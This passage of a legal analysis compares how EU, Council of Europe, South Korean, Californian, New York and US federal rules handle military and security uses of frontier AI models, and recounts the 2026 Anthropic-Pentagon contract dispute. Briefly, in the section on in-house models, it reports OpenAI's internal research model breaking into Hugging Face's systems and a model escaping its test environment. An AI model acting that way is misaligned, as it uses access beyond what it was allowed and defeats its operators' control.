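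Who counts as having modified the model may also depend on who controls its parameters. If the contractor fine-tunes the model through the provider's API, the parameters stay on the provider's servers, and the Commission might treat the fine-tuned model as the provider's own version.

### The ministry's version

The table gives the likely answers for the three supply routes in the running example and for two harder cases.

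| Version | Do the provider's Chapter V duties apply? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot and API, route (a) | Yes | None of importance |
| Ministry's version of the public model, route (b) | Probably | How much the provider must disclose about it |
| Staff and partners' version of the public model, route (c) | Probably, once the public model is on the market | Whether a court would accept the Commission's broad idea of what counts as one model |
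| A separate new model that only staff use | Unclear | Whether in-house use counts as placing on the market |
| A new model for one ministry and nobody else | Yes on the wording, but probably not in practice | How far the sovereignty objection goes |

Recital 97 allows for fine-tuning to produce a new model, but the European Commission applies that idea only when another company does the fine-tuning. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of its main training run, or has someone else do on its behalf, as part of the same model. The provider must keep the documentation and risk assessment current for as long as that model exists, and on this view both should take account of the ministry's version.

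The Code of Practice is more specific. Pistillo quotes its signatories' commitment to describe the versions of a model that they supply or use, including how the safeguards and risks differ. Taken literally, this would require the provider to report that a version with fewer refusals exists. The provider might not have to hand over the ministry's own test results, because the sovereignty objection to that is strong. Chapter V could therefore narrow the testing and information gaps for route (b), but it does not let the AI Office see what the ministry does with the model.

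The AI Office considers the theft of a model's parameters a serious incident that the provider must report. Hackers who copied the parameters from the ministry's network would have the capabilities of the public model with fewer refusals. But the provider does not run that network and might learn of the theft only if the ministry told it, which the Act does not require.

### A model for one ministry

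Under the wording of the Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model for a single EU defence ministry would owe the AI Office documentation, risk assessments and incident reports, even if no civilian will ever use the model. This is because the European Commission counts copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as placing it on the market, even when there is only one customer.

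Few governments would accept that, and the sovereignty objection is strongest here. When a provider also sells to the public, the AI Office can say it is supervising the civilian product, but it can't make that argument for a purely military model, even though such a model might be just as dangerous to civilians if stolen. A court that wanted to avoid the conflict could hold that the opening subparagraph protects the whole arrangement.

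The ministry could also avoid the question by training the model itself and keeping it in-house, because it would not be supplying the model commercially. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as recognising vehicles in satellite images, is not a general-purpose model.

### Models that stay in-house

In route (c), the staff's version comes from the same main training run as the public model, so on the Commission's broad view it is part of a model already on the market. The case of the trusted partners is even clearer, because the Commission treats a first supply to another company in the EU as placing on the market. A new model with its own training run is a difficult case if only the provider's staff use it.

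Pistillo finds four ways to bring in-house *systems* under the Act:

- A company "puts into service" a system that it supplies for its own use in the EU.
- It may also "place on the market" a system that it uses itself, if a commercial activity means any supply in a business context.
- It is a deployer if it uses the system and has an establishment in the EU.
- Even if the system runs abroad, the Act can apply when staff in the EU use its output.

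Pistillo extends this to models by relying on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An in-house model that does useful work will usually be part of a system, since it needs an interface, tools and access to the company's data. Pistillo adds that it would be perverse for the Act to cover a company's weaker in-house systems but not its best models, which companies often keep to themselves at first.

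Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they never released it. The article followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

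The contrary reading starts from Article 2(1)(a), which has no "putting into service" trigger for models. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A sentence in Recital 97 itself also supports this reading. Under that sentence, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

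Pistillo finds the contrary reading unpersuasive, but the reply to it has a weak point because it uses Recital 97 to widen what an article says. Pistillo rejects a broad reading of the research exemption on the ground that a recital cannot override an article, and a court could apply the same rule here. The court could also decide that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, which is a legitimate use of a recital.

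The European Commission takes a position between the two. Its guidelines treat in-house use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only summarises staff meetings would probably fall outside this test. A model that helps to design the next model is harder to classify, because no current product depends on it but future ones will. If the provider's staff used an unreleased model to find software flaws for an intelligence agency and handed over only the results, the model would arguably be essential to that service, and the test would cover it, subject again to the sovereignty objection.

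The exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6) is unlikely to help most companies, since it covers only models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo separates this from product-oriented research by borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as small-scale work under controlled conditions. A model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the fault would probably qualify, but a model that makes the company's training process more efficient would not. Pistillo admits that scale is a doubtful test, since particle physics at CERN is scientific research on an enormous scale.

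Where a model is developed and used may matter more than any of this. The main developers are American, and Pistillo leaves open what "on the Union market" means for a model that a company uses in-house. If only staff in California use the model and none of its output goes to Europe, it is hard to see how the Act could apply.

After the Hugging Face incident and a similar one involving Anthropic, the Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, such as the testing at the two companies, might count as placing a model on the market. It intends to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks the EU would need to update the Act if the exemption for testing and development turned out to cover a model that breaks out of its test environment.

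Pistillo's reading seems better for a finished model that staff in the EU use every day, because by then the provider has put a system into service. For a model still in testing, the opposite reading has clearer support in the text, since Article 2(8) exempts testing before a system is put into service.

### A protein model that may not count as general-purpose

Everything so far assumes that a dangerous model is general-purpose in the Act's sense. ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, may not be. A user enters what they know about a protein, such as part of its amino acid sequence or keywords for its function, and the model predicts the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* judges that this could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. These judgements are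 subjective, and the paper cites researchers who think that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

ESM3 generates proteins, not language, images or video, so it fails the Commission's quick test. The Act itself is more ambiguous. Recital 98 suggests that a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, and the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk, also mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. But the Commission can designate only a model that is already general-purpose, so a model that handles only biology may not be eligible.

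The paper puts the training computation of the smallest version at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, which would at least pass the 10^23 part of the test. But the Commission's formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for that version's 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, fails both parts of the test, and the largest reaches only about a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold.

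The paper proposes four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 now, or it could rewrite its guidelines to include models that do many tasks within one field. The legislature could let the Commission designate risky models even if they are not general-purpose. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, though that would not stop misuse inside the EU. The paper recommends immediate designation together with new guidelines.

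The European Commission may already have more room than the paper suggests to treat a model like ESM3 as general-purpose. Under its current guidelines, a model that fails the quick test can still qualify in exceptional cases if it competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their structure and describe their function. Someone would have to decide whether these are distinct tasks or variations on one. Until then, a company can probably release such a model to anyone without the duties in Article 55, even if it has no military customer or security exemption.

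## Where do other laws draw the line?

The EU exempts security work according to its purpose. Other laws base the exemption on who the user is, what kind of computer network the AI runs on, or what a government contract says. The results differ most for ordinary work inside a security body, such as the earlier example of a defence ministry official who uses the model to rank job applicants. A purpose test leaves that work under civilian law, while a test based on the user exempts it. A network test exempts the work on a classified network but not on an ordinary office laptop. Under a contract test, the exemption depends on what the provider and the ministry agreed.

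For dangerous capabilities, it matters at least as much whether the exemption also frees the model's maker.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 deals with national security and national defence in separate paragraphs (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to its national security interests, though it may still choose to apply it to its intelligence services. This exemption rests on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes matters relating to national defence from the convention altogether, with no such option or condition.

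If an intelligence agency and an army use the same model to analyse intercepted calls, the convention's reminder about human rights applies only to the agency's work. The reminder probably adds little because, as Verfassungsblog points out, the convention's explanatory report refers to obligations that states already have, such as those under the European Convention on Human Rights.

Neither Article 3(2) nor Article 3(4) of the Convention contains the word "exclusively", which does much to narrow the AI Act's exemption. A facial recognition system sold to both the police and an intelligence agency is arguably "related to" national security, although the AI Act covers its sale. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the Convention's national security exemption "blanket" and says the explanatory report applies it to any type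 of entity, including companies. "Blanket" seems too strong for Article 3(2) but about right for Article 3(4).

The convention binds states, so companies have only the duties that national law gives them. States must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking other suitable measures. A follow-up mechanism reviews how states carry out these duties, but the convention gives no one the power to inspect a model.

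The convention may cover accidents during development better than the AI Act does. Its Article 3(3) exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless someone tests them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory test that accidentally reached a real hospital's computers could meet that condition, even if nobody had planned a real-world trial.

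Only states that ratify the convention have to apply it. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) are part of a June 2025 proposal for the EU itself to join.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also exempts AI by purpose. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, Article 4(2) exempts AI for defence or security that a presidential decree designates. The EU's exemption has no comparable designation step. How much this step limits South Korea's exemption depends on the decree, since one that covered whatever the defence ministry nominated would impose no limit.

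English accounts of Article 4(2) differ on whether it says "and" or "or". The Future of Privacy Forum describes AI "developed and deployed exclusively" for defence or security, while National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University writes "developed or used solely". If the word is "and", a commercial chatbot stays within the Act when the army buys it, because it wasn't developed only for defence. If it is "or", the army's use could be exempt, much as it is in the EU.

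The difference may not matter for the army itself. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's guide, says that the Act regulates businesses that develop AI or offer it to others, but not users who merely receive it. An army that buys a chatbot for its own staff is probably such a user. The exemption therefore mainly helps contractors and public bodies that build or supply AI. APC and Jinbonet (2025), two digital rights groups, list the exemption among the Act's most disputed features, along with the lack of any banned uses.

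Article 32 contains the duties closest to the EU's rules on systemic risk. They apply to AI that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, uses cutting-edge technology and is likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly. The provider must assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system for managing them and report the results to the science ministry. Selling the same AI to the army should not end these duties for the civilian product.

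The fictional provider's model, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, is well above the EU's threshold but below South Korea's. California and New York also use 10^26. To reach it with 400 billion parameters, the provider would need about 42 trillion tokens of training text. Suppose, then, that it trains a successor of the same size on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

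South Korea's science ministry can inspect a provider's premises, demand data and order corrections. Its fines are capped at 30 million won (about $21,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer. It has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a loss of life. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports a July revision of the decree, with changes on public procurement and support for start-ups.

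### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new or substantially modified model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use. This last duty covers model versions that only the developer's staff use, and the status of such versions under EU law is much less certain.

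SB 53 has no general exemption for military customers. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to any third party for use, and a defence ministry is a third party. If the developer substantially modified the model for the ministry, it would have to publish a report on that version too. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count as deployment, so the developer could let government testers evaluate it without publishing a report.

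The definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so the provider need not assess the harm that a lawful federal cyberattack might cause. It would still have to consider whether thieves could steal a federal agency's version of the model and use it to build a weapon, because the theft is not federal activity. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a lawful operation in which the model escapes its operators' control. The exclusion mentions only the US federal government, so it does not cover the activity of a French or British ministry that uses the model.

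Developers may redact their published documents to protect national security, trade secrets, public safety or their own cybersecurity. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This seems sensible, since the developer must still do the assessment even if the public cannot read all of it. But the developer decides what to redact, and the clause does not give officials a right to read the full text.

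A clause near the end of SB 53 goes further. The law does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. "Strictly" presumably means that the developer cannot obey both, so a contract that only made compliance harder would not be enough. But the agency and the developer write the contract themselves. The agency could require the developer to tell nobody outside the federal government about failures of the agency's version of the model, and the developer could then argue that it no longer had to report them to California. The developer would not have to tell the state that it was relying on the clause, or keep a record of doing so.

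New York's RAISE Act has no such clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. She signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's wording on lawful federal activity and on redactions almost exactly.

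From January, then, a developer might rely on a Pentagon contract to withhold an incident report from California but still have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours. New York's requirement would apply only if the model were developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A lawsuit may eliminate this difference, because federal law overrides conflicting state law, and a court could decide that federal secrecy rules take precedence with or without a contract clause.

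New York's law would probably impose no duties on a government agency that trained its own frontier model, because the law's definition of a "person" ends with any "other nongovernmental organization". A company that trained the same model for the agency would still have duties.

Both laws count theft of a model's parameters as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, which is a weakness when the stolen copy belongs to a security customer. If someone copied an agency's version, no one would have to report it to either state until the theft had hurt someone. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, counts the theft itself as a serious incident.

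California's Office of Emergency Services collects the reports, and only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. New York gives the job to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting requirements. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) suggests that the department, which has long regulated cybersecurity, may seek a similar lead on AI. Neither state expressly empowers its officials to test a model or inspect how a federal agency uses it. Both states can pass incident reports to the federal government, but no federal agency has to send anything back.

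### National security systems in the US government

The US government draws the line for its own use of AI mainly by the type of information system involved. Federal information security law defines a "national security system" as one that handles intelligence, military command, weapons or other work critical to military and intelligence missions, or one that holds classified information. Systems for routine administration, such as payroll and personnel management, do not qualify merely because they support a military mission.

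The budget office's April 2025 memorandum on AI use, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. It does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. The Pentagon therefore has to follow these rules for a hiring tool on an ordinary office network, but not for the same tool on a classified network.

A test based on which network a system runs on is much easier to apply than a purpose test, because an official can look up the network and the answer does not change with each request. But it exempts everything on a classified network, however ordinary, and does not measure whether the model itself is dangerous. The rules also bind only agencies, so they affect a provider only if an agency writes them into its contracts.

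From October 2024, security agencies had a parallel set of rules. President Biden's NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came with a framework for managing AI risks in national security work. The R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the framework required agencies to keep testing, monitoring and evaluating their AI systems. The framework also banned some uses, including unlawful suppression of free speech or of access to legal counsel, and critical decisions about nuclear weapons, according to CDO Magazine's *President Biden Signs National Security Memorandum to Advance US’ Leadership in AI* (2024).

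In June 2026, President Trump signed a new memorandum, NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The White House accused the old memorandum of imposing "ideological mandates" and making the military dependent on single vendors. The framework was a separate document, but agencies had to follow it because NSM-25 required them to. It has therefore probably lost its force, whether or not anyone formally revoked it.

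The privacy group EPIC sharply criticizes the change in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. EPIC acknowledges that NSPM-11 calls for AI use to be consistent with constitutional rights, civil liberties and privacy law, but objects that agencies get little guidance on how to achieve this. The complaint seems fair, because agencies already had to obey the Constitution, and a ban on a named use is easier to check than a general instruction to respect rights. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the new memorandum also stops vendors from disabling systems the military depends on, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings.

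### Federal efforts to override state laws

The state laws could be as short-lived as the framework. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order favouring a light national AI policy and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with it. ML Strategies, a consulting firm, reported early in 2026 that the department had set up a task force for this but had taken no publicly known action.

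By June 2026 the department had joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Members of Congress from both parties had also circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Neither step had removed the duties under California's or New York's laws by then. The December order cannot remove them by itself, because overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

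Executive Order 14409, the main federal measure on testing frontier models before release, is voluntary. If Congress overrode the two state laws without replacing them, a US developer's binding duties to assess its most capable models would come mostly from foreign law.

### The laws compared

The table uses "maker" for the company that trains a dual-use model and "security user" for the army or agency that uses it.

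| Law and status | What triggers the exemption | Does the maker keep its duties? | Does the security user gain any? | Who may check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; duties for models in force | Exclusively military, defence or security purpose | Probably, under the rules for models | No | The AI Office checks the model; no civilian regulator checks the exempt use |
| Council of Europe convention; binds states that ratify it | A connection with national security or defence | Depends on national law | Nothing beyond existing international law | A follow-up mechanism reviews states |
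| South Korea's AI Basic Act; in force, with a grace period | Exclusively defence or security purpose, plus designation by decree | Yes, for the civilian product | No | The science ministry, except for exempt AI |
| California's SB 53; in force | Lawful federal activity, or a conflicting federal contract | Yes, unless the contract strictly conflicts | No | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue |
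| New York's RAISE Act; from 1 January 2027 | Lawful federal activity | Yes | No | An office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue |
| US rules for federal agencies; NSPM-11 since June 2026 | Use on a national security system | The rules give it none, except through contracts | A general instruction to respect existing law | The agencies, their inspectors general and Congress |

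A contract test can leave the largest gap in regulation, because the two parties to the contract have the strongest reasons for secrecy and can write their own exemption. A purpose test is better, but it is hard to apply to general-purpose models. South Korea's designation step would make it easier to apply if the decree were specific.

Judging by the wording alone, New York's law leaves the smallest gap in developers' duties. A developer has the same duties whether its customer is a bank or the Pentagon, and national security mainly affects what it publishes. But those duties are rather light. A large developer has to explain how it uses outside evaluators, but the law does not clearly require it to hire any, and the state cannot run its own tests on the model.

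The EU's law is stricter than New York's, requiring providers to evaluate models at a tenth of the computing threshold. If the courts confirm that this duty still applies when the military uses a model, the EU's law will probably leave the smaller regulatory gap in practice. Until then, a provider has fewer grounds under New York's law to argue that the ministry's version is exempt.

None of the laws that bind makers regulates the ministry's own conduct. Of the rules compared here, only the 2024 US framework gave security agencies detailed duties of their own, including a list of prohibited uses of AI. It relied on the agencies to police themselves. It lasted about twenty months, because one president had issued it and the next could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

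## What limits military use of a commercial model?

International humanitarian law, the armed forces' own rules and the supplier's contract can all limit a defence ministry's use of a commercial model where civilian AI law does not apply. The first two mostly concern weapons and attacks, but a ministry may want the model mainly for reading, summarising and planning. The contract can cover these uses. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government went to court after a dispute over what such a contract may forbid.

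### Humanitarian law and weapons reviews

International humanitarian law applies in any armed conflict, whatever tools the parties use. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians. They may not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must do everything feasible to verify the target. These duties fall on states and on the people who plan and order attacks. If a chatbot wrongly reports that a building is empty, the commander is still accountable for the decision to bomb it. What counts as feasible verification is less clear when nobody can fully explain how the model reached its answer.

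Humanitarian law has little to say about a government's surveillance of its own population in peacetime. That depends on constitutional and human rights law.

Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a procedure, create an international inspector or require states to publish the results. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

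Like a purpose-based exemption, this kind of review suits a missile better than a general-purpose model. A model that summarises intercepted messages resembles office software, so a ministry could reasonably conclude that it is not a weapon. But if an officer asks the same model which buildings a militia probably uses, and a colleague turns the answer into a target list, the model has influenced an attack without being part of any weapon.

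The words "means or method" are broader than "weapon", so a state could choose to review its whole process for selecting targets. But that process could include almost anything that informs a commander, and nobody expects a legal review of maps or spreadsheets. The need for review might sensibly depend on how far officers rely on a model's output without checking it independently. A ministry would still have to notice when that reliance became great enough to need a review. If it bought the model to draft letters, no new purchase would prompt a review when someone started using it to find targets.

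### The Pentagon's directive and NATO's principles

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some designs also need senior officials' approval before development and again before use.

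A model built into a weapon to suggest targets to its operator could come under the directive's lighter rules for semi-autonomous weapons. The same model on an analyst's computer probably would not, even if the analyst sent its suggestions to the same operator. The directive also exempts autonomous cyber operations, where frontier models are already very capable.

NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to analysis and planning as well as to weapons. However, they are political commitments, and a member that ignores them faces no legal penalty. Explainability is also hard to achieve with a large language model, so members may end up explaining how they supervise the model rather than why it gave a particular answer.

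### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the terms of that use in unusual detail, based largely on facts that neither side disputed.

From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers. The models' usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

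That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. As models improve, the argument about weapons could weaken, but the one about surveillance could get stronger because a better model can combine more records about more people.

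In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin noted that this would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

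Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

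### Two courts, two results

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, which sent the case to two courts, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic challenged the designation made under the Pentagon's own supply-chain law, along with the orders of 27 February, before Judge Lin in California. The challenge to the designation made under a broader federal procurement law went straight to the appeals court in Washington.

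Judge Lin blocked the measures before her in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the statute concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not contract terms that a supplier states openly. The Pentagon had earlier warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. By the summer it argued instead that the company might corrupt a future version, but the judge found no articulable reason to expect that.

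Judge Lin's order does not give suppliers a right to impose limits on the military. It says that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another.

The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during an active conflict. The judges were divided at the May hearing. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios's *Government doubles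 down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The court upheld the designation on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by the statute.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the majority's rule lets the government exclude any contractor without evidence of hostility or bad motive. That concern seems fair, because if unpredictability and a lack of trust are enough, the government could exclude a supplier of any large model. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's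 Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had won against the wider boycott but was still barred from the Pentagon's sensitive systems. In April, the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend had advised contractors that the Washington designation barred Claude only from Pentagon work on covered systems, and that they could otherwise keep doing business with Anthropic.

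The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts. In September, Michael said that it had moved about 90% of this work and would move the rest by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The work on Maven, the military's AI system for intelligence analysis and targeting, had moved months earlier.

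### Who should decide what is lawful?

The Pentagon's case is mainly about democratic authority. Voters elect the president, Congress passes the laws and courts interpret them, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A supplier that can forbid lawful operations has some power over defence policy, and the next supplier's values might be much less popular than Anthropic's. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot plan with confidence if the vendor of a critical tool keeps control over some of its lawful uses.

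Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, his objection to that arrangement is persuasive, because an officer under attack should not have to wait for a company to answer the phone.

Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. The company said its limits came from knowing how its models fail. This is a good reason for the limit on weapons, since a manufacturer often knows best what its product cannot safely do, but a weaker one for the limit on surveillance, which is largely a judgement about rights and the state of the law.

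Still, a "lawful use" standard resolves less than the Pentagon suggests. US agencies have bought commercial data on people's movements without a warrant, and a model could combine such records on a scale that Congress never considered. Ideally, Congress should decide whether to allow this, but a company that declines to help in the meantime does not seize control of the military. Anthropic's refusal did not work as a veto either, because the Pentagon had replaced the company for most classified work in little more than six months. The veto argument would be much stronger if only one company could supply a capable enough model.

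The Pentagon wants companies to restrict their other customers. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) quotes Michael as saying in June that makers must be careful about the "weaponization potential" of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which has advanced cyber capabilities. This position is consistent if lawful government use deserves different treatment from criminal use. But it makes the maker responsible for the capability while giving it no say over how its least restricted customer uses it.

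### What other suppliers accept

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its post *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists limits that sound much like Anthropic's, but the contract wording it published permits all lawful purposes and ties the limit on weapons to existing law and policy. The original non-commercial licence for FLUX.1 [dev], a downloadable image-generating model from the German company Black Forest Labs, is much stricter on paper and prohibits all military and surveillance use.

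| Supplier | Limit on weapons | Limit on surveillance | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Gov | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance of Americans | Neither the prompts nor how the Pentagon uses the model |
| OpenAI, classified agreement | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with existing law | Potentially more, since the model runs in the cloud with OpenAI's own safeguards and cleared staff |
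| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.1 [dev] licence | No military purposes | No surveillance purposes | Nothing once someone has downloaded the model |

OpenAI's limit on weapons depends heavily on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can revise. If a later version required less human control, the contract might prohibit less, unless it was tied to the older version. Anthropic's limit would not have changed with the directive. However, OpenAI may be better placed to notice a breach. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was criticising a competitor, and the evidence needed to assess the safeguards is classified.

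Mistral, Europe's best-known language model developer, also works with the military. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to run Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. This protects France from depending on a foreign supplier, but if Mistral simply hands over its models, it will see no more of how they are used than Anthropic did.

Constantin argues that a European company refusing a military use would have only its contract to rely on, because the AI Act exempts such uses. Constantin is right about the Act, but when Anthropic won in California, it relied on the Constitution and on procurement and administrative law, not on an AI law. A European supplier could try similar arguments under national law, though its prospects would be less certain.

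### Can a contract work as oversight?

Judge Lin's order describes Anthropic's usage policy as a purely contractual limit. A contract limits a ministry's conduct only if someone can notice a breach and act on it, and Anthropic could do very little of either. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitoring cannot block anything. Once the Pentagon has a model, the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down.

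Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only from a leak, a whistleblower or the Pentagon itself. Even asking questions proved risky. After an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Michael still cited the episode as a sign of hostility.

If Anthropic found that the Pentagon had breached their contract, it could sue or refuse to supply the next model. The lawsuit might fail because the evidence is secret, and the refusal would not affect the model the Pentagon already had. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract, so they usually could not enforce it, and they might not know it existed.

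Competition also weakens these limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. When only one supplier holds out, the main effect is that another gets the contract, unless the first supplier's model is so much better that the customer accepts its terms. A limit would last longer if every leading developer adopted it, but developers also change their policies. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025.

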